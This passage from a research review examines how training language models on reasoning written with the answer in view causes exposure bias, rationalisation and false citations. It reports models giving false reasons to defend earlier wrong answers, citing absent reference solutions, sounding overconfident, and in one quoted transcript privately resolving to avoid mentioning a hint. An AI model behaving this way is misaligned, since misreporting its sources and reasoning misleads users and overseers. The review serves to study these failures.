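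Scheduled sampling can teach the model wrong sequences, because the target stays the same whatever the model has guessed so far. If the caption is "a man riding a horse" and the model has guessed "a horse", the target for the next word is still "riding", which teaches the model to write "a horse riding". Gains on current models are small. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. It scored 44.7% without scheduled sampling, 46.4% with it and 49.3% with their own method. On another of their four datasets, scheduled sampling brought no gain. Their method blends the correct token's numerical representation with a mixture of the model's guesses, so the model's input nearly always includes some information about the correct token.

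Ordinary text seems far from the worst case. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave models real text to continue instead of their own. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations should have been much better. They were only somewhat better, and the damage from the models' own prefixes did not seem to grow as the text went on.

### Translations that ignore the source

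The average can hide poor performance on unfamiliar input. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on that and four other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers judged the translations, and a translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the German. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical text and 33–35% on the other texts. The system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets.

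To find out why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability the system assigned to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, it gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave both about the same probability. Once the system has written "Do not", it can predict "drive or use machines" from those two words with hardly any help from the German. On medical text, it favored the correct opening words much more strongly, so it rarely began with the wrong words.

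They then continued training with a method that avoids exposure bias, in which the system writes several translations of its own and training favours those that overlap more with the reference. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another, so about four-fifths remained. This supports a link with exposure bias, but the new method may also have reduced hallucinations because it scores whole translations, and a fluent sentence about something else scores badly. These were small translation systems trained on narrow data, so we can infer little about current language models from the rates.

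The mistranslations are unsupported specifics, but they arose without a hidden document. The system had the German sentence in its input and relied on its own earlier words instead.

### A path through a star graph

Exposure bias starts to matter only when a model has made a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can also stop a model from learning the right first step. Their test is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star. A small example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms leading out from node 4:

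- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine links in random order and asks for the path from 4 to 7. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Under teacher forcing, the model practises three predictions that matter:

1. After "4", it must write 8. Links also run from 4 to 9 and to 5, so the model has to trace back from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8 before it can choose.
2. After "4, 8", it must write 2. Only one link leads out of 8, so the model can look it up.
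3. After "4, 8, 2", it must write 7, which it can look up in the same way.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues, as the model responds to the correct prefix. The model soon gets the later nodes right by looking them up, so it learns nothing from them about tracing back from the goal. Only the first choice still requires tracing, and a single token is too little to learn tracing from. When the model generates a path on its own, it picks 9, 8 or 5 at random and then follows that arm without error, producing the path 4, 5, 10, 6, for instance.

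The experiments fit this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking an arm at random, which is right 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on some graphs with many arms. Models that wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the start, learned the task easily because every step is then a lookup. Replacing the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, which makes the lookup impossible, worked in 5 of 15 settings by Frydenlund's count.

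Frydenlund repeated the original set-up eleven times for each number of arms, and no run succeeded. Asking for only the first node, which left nothing to look up, also failed. The cheat therefore does its harm indirectly, by letting the model look up the later nodes instead of learning from them how to trace a path. But when Frydenlund kept each arm's links together and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. Teacher forcing and the cheat were both still present, so together they are not enough to cause the failure.

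*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) is the fullest rebuttal. Several small changes made the original task learnable under teacher forcing, such as hiding some of the prefix, mixing arms of different lengths, or sometimes asking for a path that ends partway along an arm. Each gives the model easier versions of the backward trace to practise on. None of them kept working as the graphs grew. In another test, the model had to list the first and last nodes of every arm in pairs, which requires following links but not choosing between arms. The model learned to do this in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled links, not planning, and expects the problem to be weaker or absent in richer tasks.

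Huang, Zhou and colleagues later found, in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), that ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy on two-armed stars, while training a model to predict two tokens ahead reached 100%. They also built a tree that branches at every step, so that no later node can be looked up. Ordinary training did begin to learn the tree as the data grew, which supports the view that easy lookups were part of the problem. On a logic puzzle that requires working out a full solution before writing the first token, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven-token prediction. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), predicting four tokens failed on a star with five longer arms, and only training on the order of the upcoming tokens solved it.

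The failure is therefore repeatable, but it depends on an unusual task. It shows that a model can learn to carry out every step after a decision without learning to make the decision. Written mathematics contains many such decisions. For example, a solution may open with "let u = x² + 1", and each later line then follows from the one before. A student model can learn to write those later lines without learning how to find the substitution.

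This can happen whether or not the writer had seen the answer. Lee and colleagues compared students trained on answer-blind and answer-conditioned reasoning. Both students trained on fixed text with correct prefixes, so teacher forcing alone cannot explain why one did worse. It could still add to the difference if writers who know the answer make more choices that they do not explain. The star graph does not show that models assert facts they cannot see, because the prompt contains every link and the goal, and the model fails to use them.

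### Defending an earlier answer

A model's own mistakes can also lead it to say things it would otherwise reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" before showing any working more than 95% of the time. These answers were often wrong, and the models then gave false reasons for them. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685.

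Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false reason in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call these claims snowballed hallucinations because the models made them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, not because they lacked the knowledge. One weakness of the check is that the right answer was always "no", so a model that favours "no" would do well. That bias could matter for the prime numbers, where the original mistake was also a "no", but it cannot explain the results for the senators and flights, where the models had first said "yes".

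Teacher forcing is a plausible explanation, though the experiment does not test it. People who write "No, it is not prime" have usually found a factor, so in training text those words are good evidence that a factor follows. The model learns this and then treats its own guess as the same evidence, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with two boxes. It then produces rationalised reasoning for an answer it supplied itself, whereas in STaR a developer supplied the answer.

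Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors on senators and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning can mislead later steps just as an early wrong answer can. *PHRBench* (2026) cites work on a similar problem in models that see images, where earlier hallucinations misled a model's later answers even though the image was still available.

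Newer models still show the effect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was more reliable overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest. Some of the clustering may arise because a model knows less about one part of a topic than another, although Chakrabarti reduced this problem by comparing claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

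Long, simple tasks give cleaner evidence, because difficulty stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully fix this, but showing them less of their history helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, the effect did not depend on model size, and it disappeared when models reasoned at length before each answer. Models that write one token at a time can therefore avoid snowballing, at least on tasks where they can work out each step afresh.

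### Changing who writes the text

On-policy training deals with exposure bias directly, because the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes. It also avoids the awkward targets of scheduled sampling. If the student writes "a horse", the teacher provides a target that can follow those words.

The teacher's advice may be poor, however, because the student's text is unfamiliar to it. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer, and that students improve more if the teacher is first trained to reach correct answers from their half-finished attempts. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), students trained only on problems they had failed came to match their teacher more closely, but their accuracy on new problems fell. When a student has already made a wrong step, the teacher predicts what follows it and may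 continue the mistake. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a trade-off in which text close to the student's own is the most relevant practice, but the teacher gives better guidance on text closer to its own.

Even a perfectly reliable teacher would leave the other mismatch in place. Who writes the text and what the teacher can see are separate choices, and each brings its own problem:

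| | Teacher sees only the student's input | Teacher also sees a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Prefix mismatch | Prefix mismatch and hint mismatch |
| Student writes the text | Neither | Hint mismatch |

Training on a larger model's answers belongs in the top left, STaR's rationalization in the top right, and on-policy self-distillation in the bottom right. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* likewise says on-policy training addresses exposure bias, but warns that a teacher with a reference solution may still pass on information the student cannot use. In the earlier example of the French firms, the student can write every word of "The firm signed its lease in" itself, but it would need to see the lease to know which city comes next.

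## Controlled fine-tuning on reasoning written with the answer in view

Student models trained on fixed text all face the same prefix mismatch. Comparing students trained on reasoning written with the answer in view to students trained on reasoning written without it can therefore show the hint's effect, provided nothing else differs. Zelikman and colleagues, who introduced rationalization, reported mostly benefits from it.

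### What STaR reported

The clearest benefit was in adding whole numbers. Without hints, the model generally had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. It learned several lengths at once when it was shown the answers to the sums it had failed. The method suits arithmetic because wrong working nearly always leads to a wrong total, so checking the total also checks most of the working. Checking the answer to a five-way multiple-choice question filters out much less bad reasoning, since a model guessing at random is right a fifth of the time.

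Hinted examples made up only about a tenth of the final training set for CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose by almost four points. For the word problems, they made up under 2% and accuracy barely changed, so that result is little evidence either way.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked twenty crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the rationales written after training to those written before, and preferred them by a wider margin to human-written ones. This is evidence that the rationales were persuasive, but a good rationalisation is persuasive too. Early in training, the model also sometimes wrote as if it knew a particular person, for example that "the king's castle is a place where he feels safe", when the question called for a general statement about castles. This failure is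 closer to feigned knowledge, but nobody compared how often it happened with and without hints.

### The one-bit experiment

Lee and colleagues made the missing comparison in July 2026. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems with and without seeing the answer, and kept the 935 it got right both ways. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the reasoning it wrote with the answer in view and another on the reasoning it wrote without it, each for a single pass. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

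| Test | Student trained on answer-blind chains | Student trained on answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on its own answer-blind reasoning left that score unchanged, while fine-tuning on its own answer-conditioned reasoning lowered it by 16 points. The drop was zero on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. AIME has only 60 problems, but the gap there was between 26 and 29 points in every run.

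Length does not explain the result. The answer-conditioned chains were shorter, with a median of about 18,000 characters, compared with 25,000 for the answer-blind chains. When Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart and trained on those, the student scored 95.0%.

The answer-conditioned student did worse partly because it failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It was also 9.5 points less accurate on the problems that both students answered. Although it had trained on shorter chains, it wrote chains 29% longer in the test. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had never practised looking for an answer it did not already have, so it wrote at length without settling on one.

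The effect also appeared in other settings. When the hint was a reference program, students lost 9.5 points on a coding test, although every program they had trained on passed its tests. A Qwen3-8B student lost 15 points when trained on chains from one unrelated model family and 10 points when trained on chains from another. A smaller student lost an average of 7 points over three runs, but losses in individual runs ranged from 0 to 17 points.

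Across eight models that each trained on their own chains, the loss from answer-conditioning ranged from 1 to 30 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned chains, but training on answer-blind chains took it to 89.7%. A developer who tried only answer-conditioned chains would conclude that they worked, and STaR's published gains could hide a similar loss.

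### Answers that come too early

To find out what the students had learned, Lee and colleagues counted how many reasoning chains were "answer-first", meaning that they stated their final answer within the first fifth of the chain. In the training data, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned chains were answer-first, against 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. The trained students differed in the same direction on new problems with no answer in view, at 48.7% against 36.5%. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap between the students was 9.4 points. Some of that gap reflects chain length, because a fifth of a long chain is more text. With a cutoff at a fixed number of characters, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

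Across the eight models, the more a visible answer raised the answer-first rate of a model's chains, the more accuracy the model lost by training on them (a correlation of 0.96). Using six of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted that Llama-Nemotron-8B would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. Eight is a small sample, though, and six of the models had only one training run. The researchers also left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell to under 5%.

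To look for the cause within the answer-conditioned chains, Lee and colleagues split them into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The students scored 64.2% and 86.2% respectively. Answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems was not responsible. They then deleted the line that first states the answer from each early-answer chain, about 1.4% of the text. The student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, which closes 83% of the gap to the answer-blind score of 94.0%.

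Stating an answer early is not necessarily feigning. The untrained Qwen3-8B does it in 39% of its solutions and is nearly always right, presumably because it solves easy problems quickly and spends the rest of the chain checking. Answer-blind chains for the 438 "early" problems did it 49% of the time, and training on them was harmless. The answer-conditioned chains differ in how little work comes before the answer, which appears within the first twentieth of the reasoning in 42% of them, compared with 13% of the answer-blind ones. A model that has been told the answer can state it that early, but a student model that copies the habit can only guess.

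The answer-conditioned student's early answers fit this explanation. Of its 62 wrong solutions, 74% stated their final answer in the first fifth, compared with 45% of its correct solutions. That looks like the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found. But hard problems might cause both early guesses and wrong answers, and there is no matching figure for the answer-blind student. The measure also records only where the answer appears, so it treats an honest guess ("suppose it is 12, and check") the same as unearned confidence ("the answer is clearly 12"). The experiment is therefore good evidence that rationalised reasoning makes bad training text, but weaker evidence that the student itself rationalises.

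### The answer or the instruction?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the harm comes from the answer itself or from the request to reach it. They left the answer in view and changed the request.

| What the writer saw | Student's MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Answer, with a request to reason toward it | 78.9% |
| Answer, with a request to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
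| Answer, with neutral wording ("final-check") | 93.7% |
| Answer, with neutral wording ("out-of-band") | 94.3% |
| No answer | 95.1% |

Changing the instruction removes most of the loss, even with the answer still in view when the reasoning is written. The loss falls from 16.2 points to 4.3 with the derive-first instruction and to 1.3 and 0.7 with the neutral wordings. The last two figures may be slightly too low because those students trained with a different memory-saving technique. An answer-blind student that used the same technique scored 96.2% in its one run, and measured against that score, the losses would be nearer 2.5 and 1.9 points.

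This rules out the simplest version of the worry, that any text written with a hint in view is bad to learn from. It also fits the theory, because a student can in principle work out the answer to a mathematics problem, so text written with the answer in view need not contain anything the student cannot reproduce. But a request to justify the answer changes the text in a way that depends on having the answer.

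The harm depends on the hint as well as the wording, because an instruction to argue toward the answer works only if the prompt includes the answer. Qwen3-8B had solved all 935 problems unaided, so under neutral wording it could ignore the answer and do the problem. Developers mostly use hints when the model has failed, as in STaR, and a model that cannot derive the answer may have to work backward from it, even under neutral wording.

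Lee and colleagues also tested hinted chains on problems the model had failed, using the usual request to reason toward the answer. They added these chains to a set of correct answer-blind chains, so that 46% of the combined set was answer-conditioned. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the added chains were all correct and covered new problems. With a second model and a smaller share of hinted chains, it fell by 1.5 points. It is still unknown whether neutral wording would help on problems the model cannot solve, which is the case developers care about most.

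### Telling the writer to hide the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that another possible remedy, forbidding the writer from revealing the answer, can make the reasoning depend more on the answer. For ordinary chat requests, they gave the writer a complete response as the hint and asked for reasoning that could have led to it. They measured dependence on the response in three ways.

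- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It ignores words already in the request and gives rarer words more weight.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much more predictable each next token of the reasoning becomes when the model can see the response.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the response is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning, as a fraction of how hard it was to predict before.

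Trajectory anchoring is the closest to the theory. For a request Q, a response A and reasoning R of T tokens, it is

(1/T) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)],

where H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. It resembles the mutual information in Yang and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss that a student without the hint cannot remove. To save computation, Peng and colleagues estimated it at five points in each piece of reasoning.

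They compared a neutral prompt with one that told the writer not to reveal or hint at the response, and with a harsher version that threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". On their scale, reasoning written without the response scores 0 and a typical method scores 50. Under the two prohibitions, the reasoning mentioned the response slightly less, with lexical anchoring falling from 41.9 to about 40. But it depended on the response more from one token to the next, with trajectory anchoring rising from 47.5 to about 52.6. Probabilistic anchoring fell by two or three points.

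Peng and colleagues explain this with the psychology of thought suppression, in which people told not to think of a white bear must keep it in mind to know what to avoid. They have not checked whether the model does something similar internally, although they list experiments that could. The effect is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to at most 50.8, and an earlier measure of theirs no longer showed a clear rise once they calibrated it against reasoning written without the response.

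Their own method gives the writer a plan to follow:

1. The writer sees the request and the response and drafts a skeleton, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate or backtrack, and a short description of the operation that leaves out its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed and "calculate 0.5" is not.
2. With the response still in view, the writer expands the skeleton into full reasoning.

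This lowered all three measures, with trajectory anchoring falling to 33.3. It also improved the models trained on the reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat requests, after training on neutral reasoning, 52.8 with the harsher prohibition and 56.3 with skeletons. On a test of long conversations, the harsher prohibition lowered the score by five points and skeletons raised it by one. Another version reached 59.5 on ArenaHard, but the model that wrote its reasoning had first been trained on skeletons built from a stronger model's reasoning, so the stronger model may account for some of that gain.

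Peng and colleagues also report a large fall in mathematics scores. Qwen3-8B went from 70.0% on AIME 2025 to 33.3% after training on neutral reasoning, and to 40.0% with skeletons. They attribute the fall to habits learned from answer-driven reasoning. The difference between 33.3% and 40.0% may well come from how the writer used the response. But the larger fall from 70.0% could come from the training data, which consisted of chat requests with little advanced mathematics, and this comparison has no student trained on reasoning written without the response. A smaller ArenaHard comparison does include that control. Reasoning written without a supplied response scored 45.2, neutral reasoning with one scored 44.0, and skeletons scored 48.2. With neutral reasoning, supplying the response lowered the score by about a point, as the hint did with Lee and colleagues' neutral wordings.

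The prohibition and the derive-first instruction both keep the answer out of the reasoning, yet the prohibition deepened dependence and the derive-first instruction undid most of the damage. This is probably because a mathematics problem determines its answer, so a writer told to derive it can actually do so. No reasoning leads to the exact content of one particular chat response, so a writer who must arrive at that response without mentioning it can only write reasoning that avoids it.

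The reasoning in one of the neutral examples includes self-praise for matching "the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". The student will have no provided response, so training on such a sentence teaches it to cite a source that isn't there.

### Worked solutions for invented rules

Xu counted references of this kind in November 2026, in a study that also shows how a hint's cost can escape an ordinary test. A two-billion-parameter model, MiniCPM5-2B, had to learn the two rules of the invented battery cell. One rule gives the charge the cell can deliver at a current I:

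Q = Q_nom × (1 − k√(I / I_ref)).

Suppose Q_nom is 15 ampere-hours, k is 1/6 and I_ref is 4 amperes. At 16 amperes the cell can deliver 10 ampere-hours. Running it for 15 minutes uses 4 ampere-hours, so a cell that was 80% charged drops to 40%. A model that treated the capacity as constant, as a simple battery formula does, would predict 53%.

The model wrote responses to 128 practice questions like this one, either from the rule sheet alone or from the sheet and a worked solution. Neither prompt instructed it to reach a given answer. Xu kept the responses with correct final answers, removed the sheet and any solution from the prompt, and trained one set of students on each kind of response. The students were then tested on forward questions, which were like the practice ones, and composition questions, which had two stages, such as a discharge at one current followed by a discharge at another.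 For composition questions, the student had to apply a rule twice and carry the first result into the second stage, which no practice question required.

On questions with numerical settings absent from training, both groups of students got 87.5% of the forward questions right. On composition, the sheet-only students scored 58.3% and the worked-solution students 23.6%. A developer who tested only on questions like the practice ones would have seen no difference, and would probably have chosen worked solutions because they made the training text shorter and cheaper. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the students trained on shorter text wrote more when they struggled. On an earlier set of composition questions, their median answer was nearly twice as long.

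The hint's share of this gap is less certain. The worked solutions were shorter, so students trained on them saw fewer tokens. Xu roughly equalised the token counts by giving those students ten passes through their data instead of six. On the earlier set of questions, this narrowed the gap from 24.3 points to 16.3, which still passed a test fixed in advance. In a replication with newly written training texts, the gap was 14.6 points at six passes each but only 6.2 after equalising (95% interval −6.3 to 18.8), which failed the test. The difference in training amount could explain much of the effect, and in the replication perhaps all of it. A previous study by Xu, on familiar battery questions, also fell short of its criterion after a similar correction.

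The study has a single author and covers one invented domain. It compares the two kinds of text on one small model, with 48 composition questions per test, and programs and a language model did all the marking. Xu also tried giving the writer only the final answer, but in two attempts the students trained on that text did too poorly on forward questions for a fair comparison, and a third attempt gave an ambiguous result. Still, the study is a useful check on the neutral-wording result, because a hint with a neutral instruction may do harm that would not show up on a test resembling the training questions. Kim and colleagues also found losses in mathematics after fine-tuning on responses written with a full solution in view.

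### Citing what is not there

The evidence on absent sources is much clearer. The worked-solution students referred to a worked solution or a sheet in 76–85% of their answers, although their prompts contained neither. The sheet-only students did so in 1–6% of answers and the untrained model in 2%. The difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the worked-solution students refer to sources they don't have, though the figures are counts of matching phrases in the students' reasoning, and Xu does not claim that the phrases cause the errors.

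The experiment also helps decide whether leaked phrases come from accumulated noise or faithful imitation. 81% of the training texts for one rule and 96% for the other mention the worked solution. The students' rate is close to that, as expected if they were imitating their teacher, although the comparison is rough because their count also includes mentions of a sheet. If imitation is the cause, developers will have to keep the phrases out of the training text.

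The sheet-only students also learned from hint-conditioned text, but they hardly ever cited the sheet. This may be because the sheet opens with "You know these relations", which presents the rules as the model's own knowledge, while the worked solution came under its own heading. If so, a developer could prevent many false citations by changing how the prompt introduces a hint.

### Answering questions that have no answer

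Twelve of Xu's test questions concerned a part of the cell whose law nobody had given, so the correct answer was that the value is undetermined. The untrained model gave this answer on 4 of the 12 in each of two attempts. After six passes on sheet-only text, neither of the two students tested gave it on any. They usually calculated a specific but unsupported value by applying a rule they had learned, or a familiar one from physics, to a part it did not govern.

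The behaviour-cloning argument predicts this result, since every practice question had an answer and the habit of answering carried over. But the result does not show that the hint caused the change, because practice on 128 answerable questions might have had the same effect however the answers were produced. A control without the sheet was impossible because the untrained model could not answer those questions. The result is also small, a fall from four to zero on twelve questions.

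Leaving the hint in the student's prompt during training avoids a mismatch. Xu did this with the same sheet-only texts, and when tested without the sheet, the students got 0% of forward questions right in both runs. The rules were always available on the sheet during training, so training didn't require the students to store them. Keeping the hint makes sense when it will also be there in use, as a retrieved document usually is, but not when the model is meant to work without it.

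### False steps behind correct answers

Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and the answer-blind one 37.6%, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU they were within a point of each other. Lee and colleagues reason that choosing an option takes little derivation. However, these students were trained on mathematics. The result shows that the damage did not spread to these tests, but it doesn't show what happens when the training questions are themselves multiple-choice. GPQA-Diamond may also have been insensitive to a loss in this set-up, because the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% here and 58.1% in Peng and colleagues' set-up, so it may not have been reasoning as well as it can.

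Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) cover the missing case in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that a much larger DeepSeek model had written for US medical licensing questions. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question, the model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but its explanations got worse. Another language model, judging each step separately, found factual errors in 50.3% of steps, up from 30.6% before training. Two clinicians who marked 450 steps without knowing their source found increases of about 13 points. In one case, the model chose the right option both before and after training, but after training its explanation confused an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate.

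The teacher wrote most explanations without seeing the answer. For questions it kept getting wrong, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to write reasoning that led there. This is STaR's rationalization, except that a larger model writes the explanations. These explanations made up 4.3% of the training set. When the student was retrained without them, the average rise in errors on 500 questions fell from 16.0 points to 11.8, or by about a quarter. Removing them also removed training text on some of the hardest questions, so the hint may not account for the whole difference.

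The other three-quarters came from explanations written without the answer. A weaker teacher needed the answer more often, for 11% of its explanations, yet its student's error rate rose only to 41.1%. The larger teacher also had more medical knowledge than its student, and only 17.3% of its own steps contained an error. Its student appears to have learned to write confident clinical detail at the teacher's level without the knowledge to get it right. Goldberg described the same mismatch for models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and a developer cannot fix it by deleting a hint from the teacher's prompt.

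## Self-distillation from a teacher that sees the solution

Students trained with on-policy self-distillation also claim to have seen solutions, although the method looks safer than copying a teacher's text. The student writes every word without the hint, and the teacher only scores the words. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the trained model had to judge whether the average of a sample of prices lay within a dollar of the population average. It assumed that the sample had nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values", but its prompt contained no reference solution.

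Papers on self-distillation often report such claims together with fewer expressions of doubt and lower accuracy, as if the three were one problem, but they can occur separately. For instance, a model that stops saying "maybe" is overconfident only if it is wrong more often than its tone implies.

### Claims to have seen a solution

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that answers questions about images, on problems that a smaller model had failed on all four attempts. The teacher's hint was a verified chain of reasoning from a much larger model. Over 100 training steps, the student referred to the hidden information more and more often. Its accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

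These two trends are only loosely linked, since references to absent solutions and accuracy rose together during the first steps. In a later comparison of methods, the self-distilled model averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks, up from 51.5% before training. That score may come from a checkpoint near the early peak, but it suggests that a model can start to cite absent solutions and still be slightly more accurate than it was before training.

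Yang and colleagues also tried two variants that give the student less information from the teacher. The full method compares the probabilities of every possible next token. One variant uses only the teacher's most probable token as the target, and the other adjusts only the student's most probable token. References to hidden information increased under all three methods. They were most common when the target was the teacher's top token and least common when training adjusted only the student's top token.

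They explain that more of the hint reaches the student when the teacher's judgment affects more tokens. By that measure the full method should leak most, but it doesn't, so they add that a single target concentrates the hint's influence. Faithful imitation of the teacher would explain the same ordering more simply, though this is an inference they did not test. For example, if the teacher gives "reference" a probability of 60% after "But wait, the", the full method trains the student toward 60%, while the variant with the teacher's top token trains it toward 100%. The variant with the student's top token can directly strengthen "reference" only where the student already ranks it first, so the phrase spreads slowly.

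The main contrary result comes from Penaloza and colleagues, who trained models to handle requests to an online shop by calling software tools. In their main method, the teacher and student share one set of weights. The teacher writes the attempts with the hint in its prompt, and training rewards completing the task. A program flagged any attempt containing one of ten terms, such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information".

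The share of flagged attempts rose during training, but the teacher wrote those attempts with a hint in its prompt, so its mentions of the hint were accurate. The relevant test is whether the model also mentions a hint when it has none. When Penaloza and colleagues evaluated Qwen3-8B in the student's role, without a hint, the share of flagged attempts did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps.

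This is good evidence that training with hints doesn't always teach a model to cite them, but weaker evidence about on-policy self-distillation, for three reasons. In one version of the main method, training updates only the teacher's role and the student changes only through shared weights, so a student from that version would never have been trained to use the teacher's wording. The final experiments also penalised the flagged terms, and the evaluated model may have been trained with that penalty. Finally, the list of ten terms misses other wordings, such as "reference solution", the phrase in the example from Yang and colleagues.

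The penalty slightly lowered the share of flagged attempts and left task performance unchanged. The frequency of hint mentions can therefore change without a change in task success, at least while the hint is present.

Hints that gave only the names of the right tools produced the most flagged attempts. Hints that also gave the arguments for each tool produced fewer, even though they contained more information. So the amount of hidden information does not predict how often a model mentions it. A bare list of names may need more interpretation, which could lead the model to discuss it more, but nobody has tested this.

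Keyword counts can also be hard to interpret. In a transcript from an early travel-planning run, the model's private reasoning includes the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically". The program would flag this line whether the model was planning to conceal a hint in its prompt or referring to a hint that wasn't there.

Xu's battery experiment helps reconcile these results. Both groups of students had learned from hints, but only the group whose training text was full of references to a worked solution often made such references afterward. The wording of the training target therefore seems to matter more than whether the teacher had a hint.

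### Fewer expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues measured how showing a model the solution changes its writing. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts, then had it answer them with different hints. They counted ten words that often mark doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below divides these counts by the average length of the answers.

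| What the model could see | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its private reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

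The drop from 182.5 to 8.8 is partly due to length, since the guided responses are about a seventh as long, but the rate per thousand tokens also falls by two-thirds. Giving the model a short write-up of the solution raised accuracy to 78% and left the rate almost unchanged, so access to a solution does not by itself remove expressions of doubt. They mostly disappeared when the model was also given someone's reasoning.

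The guided model's confidence is justified because it is right 98% of the time, but a student that solves 30% of these problems will sound too confident if it learns to write in the same tone.

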